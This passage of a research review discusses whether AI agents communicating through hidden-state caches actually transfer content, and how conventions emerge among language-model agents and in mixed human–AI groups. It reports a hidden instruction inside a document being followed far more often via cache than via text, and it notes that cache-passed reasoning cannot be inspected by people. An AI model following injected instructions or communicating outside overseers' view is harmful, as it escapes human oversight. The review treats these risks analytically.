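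On the ordinary questions, swapping the caches made almost no difference. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 models and benchmarks, accuracy with the right cache ranged from 0.4 points lower to 1.5 points higher than with another question's cache. In each case, Cheng and colleagues could rule out an effect of 2.8 points, the size they took from the developers' claim. Mistral-Nemo showed no advantage either, though its results were too noisy to rule out an effect of that size. Replacing the cache with random numbers lowered accuracy to nearly zero, so the receivers were not ignoring it.

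In the MedQA column, the right cache beat the zero-filled one by 14.7 points. Of these, 3.7 points reflect damage from the zeros, since scores were higher with no cache than with a zero-filled one. Another 10.6 points came from having any real cache, and only 0.4 from having the right one. Part of the 10.6-point gain was formatting, because 554 of 2,500 answers were unreadable without a cache and only 34 with the right one. A cache can also lower scores, as with Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, which scored 95.6% without one and 88.3% with the right one.

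So a LatentMAS receiver can use the source's content when it lacks the information itself, but higher benchmark scores are not evidence that it used that content. Neither are Chen and colleagues' large gains on questions the receiver had seen, since they did not test those questions with swapped caches.

Even when the receiver needs the sender's content, the channel may fail to carry it. Cheng and colleagues repeated the private-facts test with Cache-to-Cache, a system that learns to project one model's cache into another's and fuse the two. With its released mapping from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, the receiver scored 23.0% with the right cache and 22.7% with the cache from another question. Chen and colleagues likewise found that Cache-to-Cache scored at most 3% on MATH-500 when the receiver had not seen the question. KVComm, which passes only some layers of the cache between copies of one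 model, carried part of the content, since the receiver scored 31.6% with the right cache and 22.6% with the wrong one.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026), a smaller audit of LatentMAS, found more benefit from using the right problem's cache in some cases. On MATH-500, that cache raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15.0 points, while a cache from another problem raised it by 8.3. Zhang and Emu also had the receiver produce its own message with similar computation. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did about as well with its own message as with the other agent's, so even useful content may not require a second agent. These estimates are rough because each test used only 40 to 100 questions.

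### Accuracy, cost and inspection compared with text

In Khare's experiments, a text hint led to higher accuracy than a blended cache on all four benchmarks when the 4B model helped the 8B model, but lower accuracy when the 8B model helped the 4B model. The hint was only one sentence long and was not allowed to give the answer, so a fuller message might have done better.

Jin and colleagues report a clearer advantage for passing caches rather than text between copies of Qwen3-8B. When they inserted ten sentences from unrelated problems into a worked solution, the receiver still finished the problem 93% of the time from the cache and 47% of the time from text. This is surprising because their method assumes that having the cache is nearly equivalent to reading the text. Some other difference between the two conditions, such as the prompt's layout, may have contributed.

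The savings in computation are easier to establish. They arise because the source doesn't have to write a message for the receiver to read. With the 8B model as the source and the 4B model as the receiver, Khare measured 0.12 seconds to the first token of the answer, compared with 1.47 seconds for text. The whole answer took 2.6 seconds instead of 3.9, a proportionally smaller saving because writing the answer takes the same time either way. For a text of 32,000 tokens, Heo and colleagues' mapping from Qwen3-14B to 32B was 25 times as fast as having the receiver read the text.

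Internal states take more storage and bandwidth than text. Chen and colleagues estimate 27 to 30 megabytes per message, compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes for text. A learned mapping works for only one ordered pair of models, so ten different models would need 90 mappings for each to send messages to all the others. Text requires no mappings and works even with models whose developers keep the internals private.

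People can read a text message, search it later and notice problems in it. Liu considers this the decisive advantage of text, and recommends caches mainly for intermediate steps that no user needs to see. Those steps can still matter for safety. Jin and colleagues hid an instruction to answer in Chinese in the middle of a long document. The receiver followed it 73% of the time when it got the cache and 16% when it got text. Jin and colleagues count the higher rate as an advantage, since the agent was supposed to carry out every task in the document, but the receiver might also follow an attacker's instruction passed through the cache.

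If the cache comes from a document, a developer can at least keep the document and inspect it. But LatentMAS agents also pass on reasoning that leaves no text to inspect, because they feed hidden states back into the model instead of choosing tokens. Swapping caches can show whether this reasoning affects the receiver's answer, but not what it contains.

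## Whose words and conventions prevail in repeated interaction

Agents that interact repeatedly can settle on something none of them had at the start, such as which word to use for an object, whereas an answer or cache that one model passes to another exists before the exchange. The choice of word is a convention if the group shares it and other words would have worked equally well. The agents that change least during these interactions often have the most influence on the convention, but they can also prevent the group from agreeing.

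### Learning speed and the shape of a code

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*, studied small neural networks that had to invent a code from nothing. Their speaker–listener game goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. The speaker sees an object with four attributes, each of which has four possible values, and sends a message of up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. The listener then has to name the attributes. If q(vₖ | m) is the probability that the listener gives to the true value of attribute k after message m, the speaker's reward is

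R = ¼ Σₖ log q(vₖ | m)

and the listener trains to raise the same quantity. It reaches its maximum of zero when the listener is certain of all four correct values. The symbols mean nothing at first, so at least one agent has to adapt to the other.

Two speakers and two listeners played in random pairs. After each game, an agent updated its weights with probability p, and the researchers varied the ratio of the speakers' p to the listeners'. When the speakers learned faster, they used nearly the same messages as each other and fewer synonyms. They also gave similar objects more similar messages, and the listeners did better on objects that had not appeared in training. When the listeners learned faster, the effects were reversed. Changing both probabilities while keeping their ratio fixed made little difference.

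If the listener learns so fast that it nearly converges between the speaker's updates, it adapts to the speaker's accidental habits, and these become the code. For example, if the speaker calls a red object sometimes "aa" and sometimes "ab", the listener learns that both mean red. The speaker gets the full reward either way, so it has no incentive to drop the synonym.

Now suppose the speaker learns faster than the listener. An untrained listener might give "red" a probability of 0.30 after "aa" and 0.26 after "ab". The speaker gets slightly more reward for "aa" and settles on it, and the listener slowly becomes more certain that it means "red". The listener's accidental starting preferences have therefore shaped the code. Few messages give the highest reward, so the code has few synonyms, and two speakers with the same listeners tend to find the same code. Rita and colleagues also suggest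 that fast speakers find codes that slow listeners can learn easily, which would explain why similar objects get similar messages.

*Emergent Communication* (2022) makes these pressures explicit by splitting the loss into two parts. When the listener has to reconstruct an object x from a message m, the split is

E[−log q(x | m)] = H(X | M) + E[KL(p(x | m) ‖ q(x | m))]

where p(x | m) is the probability that the speaker was describing x when it sent m. The first term is the ambiguity of the speaker's code. The second measures how far the listener is from the best possible reading of it. Suppose the speaker uses one message for a red object three times in four and for a blue one otherwise, while the listener guesses evenly. The loss is 0.693, of which 0.562 is ambiguity that only the speaker can remove. The listener can remove the other 0.131 by learning the three-to-one ratio. A fast listener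 keeps the second term close to zero, so the speaker has to avoid ambiguity but feels little pressure to suit its listener.

Rita and colleagues found that when agents learned at different speeds, increasing the group from 2 speakers and 2 listeners to 20 of each led speakers to use more similar messages for similar objects, a gain of 22% on the usual measure. Groups with uniform learning speeds showed no such gain. Still, no large group did better than the best small one.

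### Rewards for influencing and being influenced

Developers can also reward influence directly. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agent k a bonus for changing what other agents do:

c = Σⱼ KL( p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) )

Here aₖ is the action agent k took, aⱼ is the action of another agent, j, and sⱼ is j's situation. To get the second distribution, the program replaces aₖ with other actions k might have taken and averages j's responses. Agent k's total reward is a weighted sum of c and its reward from the game.

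Suppose k goes left or right equally often, and j copies it 90% of the time. Overall, j also goes each way half the time, so the bonus averages 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. This average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much one reveals about the other. It would be just as high if j did the opposite of k 90% of the time, so the bonus rewards influence even when j doesn't adopt k's choices.

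In two games about collecting apples, groups with the bonus earned more in total. One influencer learned to move only when it was going to get an apple, which let another agent infer that there was an apple outside its own view. Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent could also influence others in ways that don't help them. They think this is less likely when the bonus rewards messages, because the receivers train only on the game's own reward and can ignore useless messages.

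Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, added a reward for being influenced. Two agents move around a circular line and sense only whether they are crossing something, which could be the partner, the partner's shadow or a fixed object. Each agent's reward depends on

I(own earlier actions; later observations) + I(earlier observations; own later actions)

where I is mutual information. The first term rewards influence, and the second rewards "impressionability". The program pays for recent increases in the two quantities, so a fixed routine eventually stops earning anything.

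When the researchers kept only the influence term, the agents spent as much time in contact as before. They took turns influencing each other, and an agent that comes close enough to influence its partner also gives the partner a chance to influence it. In a second task, only the first agent knew which half of the line the second should be in, and only the first was rewarded when the second went there. The first agent learned to guide its partner when both terms were used, but did worse with influence alone, probably because the second agent no longer gained anything by following.

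### Internal states that align before the agents' models

Agents can represent a situation the same way long before they have learned the same things about it. Tsubamoto and Horii (2026), in *Dynamic Representational Synchrony through Collective Predictive Coding*, simulated a parent and an infant that together regulate the infant's energy and temperature, which form a 6 by 6 grid of states. The parent knows what feeding or sleep does to the infant's body but has to learn what the infant's cues mean. The infant senses its own state but has to learn what the actions do.

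The two agents choose each action by agreeing on a sign for it. One proposes a sign, and the other accepts with probability

min(1, P(proposed sign) / P(current sign))

using its own probabilities. If the listener gives "sleep", the current sign, a probability of 0.4 and "eat" a probability of 0.1, it accepts a change to "eat" a quarter of the time. Neither agent needs access to the other's internal state.

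The agents' estimates of the infant's state became nearly identical after about 20 iterations of two actions each, but each agent needed about 500 iterations to learn what it had to know. The parent could align early because it knew the last action and its likely effect. For example, an infant that has just eaten is probably not hungry, whatever its cues mean. Two-way negotiation kept the infant in a better state than letting the parent decide everything, and letting the infant decide was worst.

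The early alignment is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because both agents were tracking the same body and the researchers gave them the same preferences and meanings for the signs. Scrambling the order of the infant's states made the two agents much less similar, but it also broke the link between those states and the body. Comparing the agents' states when only one of them decides would be more informative.

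### Naming games between language models

Language models already share a vocabulary, so the question is which of its words a group settles on. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention a wider group.

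The copies still agreed on a single letter, within about 15 rounds in three of the four models. With only two letters to choose from, Llama-3.1-70B almost always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch. An agent can therefore carry a letter from one partner to the next, and small differences in popularity grow until one letter has replaced the others.

Groups can consistently favor one letter even if the model has no preference at first. Llama-3.1-70B initially chose Q and M about equally often, but it responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Over many interactions, such differences lead the whole group to adopt the same letter. All 40 groups of Llama-3-70B agents choosing between Q and M settled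 on M.

The researchers tested whether a minority could overturn a convention by starting groups in full agreement and adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. The share needed depended on the model and on the letter. In Llama-3-70B, 2% was enough to overturn the weaker convention, or one agent in a group of 48. In Llama-2-70b-Chat, overturning the stronger convention took a majority of 67%. Llama-3.1-70B groups abandoned their weaker convention without any committed agents. So a committed agent has great influence when it pushes toward a letter the others are already inclined to choose, and much less otherwise. The model's own inclinations may also have helped the biased agents in the earlier debate networks.

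The thresholds are not strictly comparable between models, because Llama-3-70B had a shorter memory and a different time limit. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) defines the threshold more uniformly, as the smallest share of committed agents that flips a group in at least half of 200 runs.

Larger groups do not seem to be safer. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly the group's current opinion pulls on an agent in groups of 20 to 500 agents. In three models, the majority's pull stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups got larger, while the agents' own bias toward one opinion tended to shrink.

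Barrie and Törnberg object that the models in the naming game might recognise it from their training data and reproduce the known outcome. They also argue that agents that keep a matching letter will trivially agree. Flint Ashery and colleagues, in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), answer that every model they asked thought the game had only two players. If agents locked in their first match, different pairs would get stuck on different letters. A remembered script would also not explain why a minority can overturn an established convention. These are good arguments that agreement arises from the interactions. But all the agents in a group were copies of one model, so the choice of letter still reflects how that model responds to its history more than any negotiation between different views.

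### AI agents in human groups

In groups that mix people with AI agents, members have different starting points. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 describe the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. In each round, randomly paired partners each wrote a description, then read each other's and got a similarity score. The agents ran Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

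The researchers converted each description into a vector and measured how far each participant moved toward the other side's average in the first round. This is the comparison with a partner's starting position that the question of direction requires. Consensus strength is the average similarity of the group's final descriptions:

| Share of AI agents | Consensus strength | Who moved further toward the other side |
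|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | about 0.75 | Agents, but the difference could be chance |
| 33.3% | 0.534 | People |
| 50% | about 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 0.725 | People |

A few agents seemed to help people agree on their own conventions, an intermediate share disrupted agreement, and a large majority restored it around the agents' conventions. Groups with few agents kept people's analogies, in words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 75% agents listed triangles and squares. The agents' words spread at a smaller share of agents than their overall way of describing the shape. When agents made up only a third of the group, they already accounted for 60.7% of the influence on the final vocabulary.

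The agents had two advantages. Their first descriptions were already similar, and they changed them less from round to round than people did. To test the second advantage, Chen and colleagues told the agents in a one-third minority to keep their own wording. This more than doubled their influence on the concepts relative to the words, but consensus fell by a further 9.6%. Telling them to adopt their partners' wording reduced that relative influence by 43% without a detectable effect on consensus. A weaker model, whose descriptions were less consistent, disrupted the group much less.

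People were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, and more willing if it was close to their own or to the group's average. In the group where 75% of members were agents, the reluctance to adopt AI descriptions reversed, although people there agreed less with the final description. Chen and colleagues interpret this as conformity. They suggest that once most descriptions resemble the agents', people go along with wording they don't much like.

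The pattern across shares needs replication. The comparison at 12.5% included only three agents, the number in one group of 24, so each share seems to have been tested in a single group. Two groups of people could easily differ this much without any agents. The reversal at 75% comes from only six people. The ratings were collected after the game and show how willing people said they were. By then, a clumsy description may itself have made them think the author was an AI.

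### Whether similar wording shows adoption

Two agents can use the same words because one adopted them from the other, or because both would have used them anyway. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. They had pairs of GPT-5 agents describe abstract shapes to each other, then created artificial pairs by combining one agent's rounds with those of an agent from a different pair that was describing the same shape at a similar stage. The agents in an artificial pair never talked to each other, so neither could have adopted their shared words from the other.

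When agents were paired with their real partners, 97.9% of turns contained at least one label both partners used. The share was 98.2% in artificial pairs, whose members had not talked to each other. In a human comparison group, about one turn in five contained a shared label in real pairs, and very few did in artificial pairs. The agents' overlap therefore points to shared training and a shared task, whereas the human overlap depended on having talked.

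However, the measure could hardly detect adjustment between the agents because their turns were so long. They averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, so nearly every turn was bound to contain some shared label. A finer measure of how much shared material the agents reused was slightly higher for real pairs in the middle rounds.

The length of the descriptions is better evidence. By late in the game, people used only about 30% as many content words as at the start, as descriptions like "the one that looks like a dinosaur" became "the dinosaur". The agents stayed at around 90%. The task didn't reward the agents for brevity, but it didn't reward people for it either. Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-5, so other models may behave differently.

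Other experiments show that models do adapt to a conversation. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen models take over one speaker's turns in existing human dialogues. They compared the previous turn with the model's reply, the original human reply, and a random line from another conversation. The models matched the length of the previous turn more closely than random lines did in 81% of cases, and more closely than the human replies did in 62.5%. They also reused more of its words than people did in 79% of cases. Models with only pretraining generally adapted more than those with chat training, which were often closer to the human level.

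The random lines came from other conversations, so some of the models' advantage over them comes from staying on topic. The human replies are a stricter comparison because they answer the same turn. Strong matching need not involve a social motive; Blevins and colleagues suspect it comes from pretraining, which teaches models to continue a text in a consistent style.

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, found a similar effect between two models. They prompted the agents to start with different styles, and the agents' sentence structures became more alike as they talked. Different starting styles give the agents something to adopt from each other, which two copies of GPT-5 describing the same shape mostly lack. But the agents could also become more alike if their prompted styles wore off and both returned to the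 model's default.

Artificial pairs could separate these explanations here too. If an agent moves further toward its partner's initial style than toward that of an agent it never interacted with, but which began with the same instructions as the partner, the conversation itself has had an effect. If it moves equally far toward both, it may just be returning to its usual way of writing.
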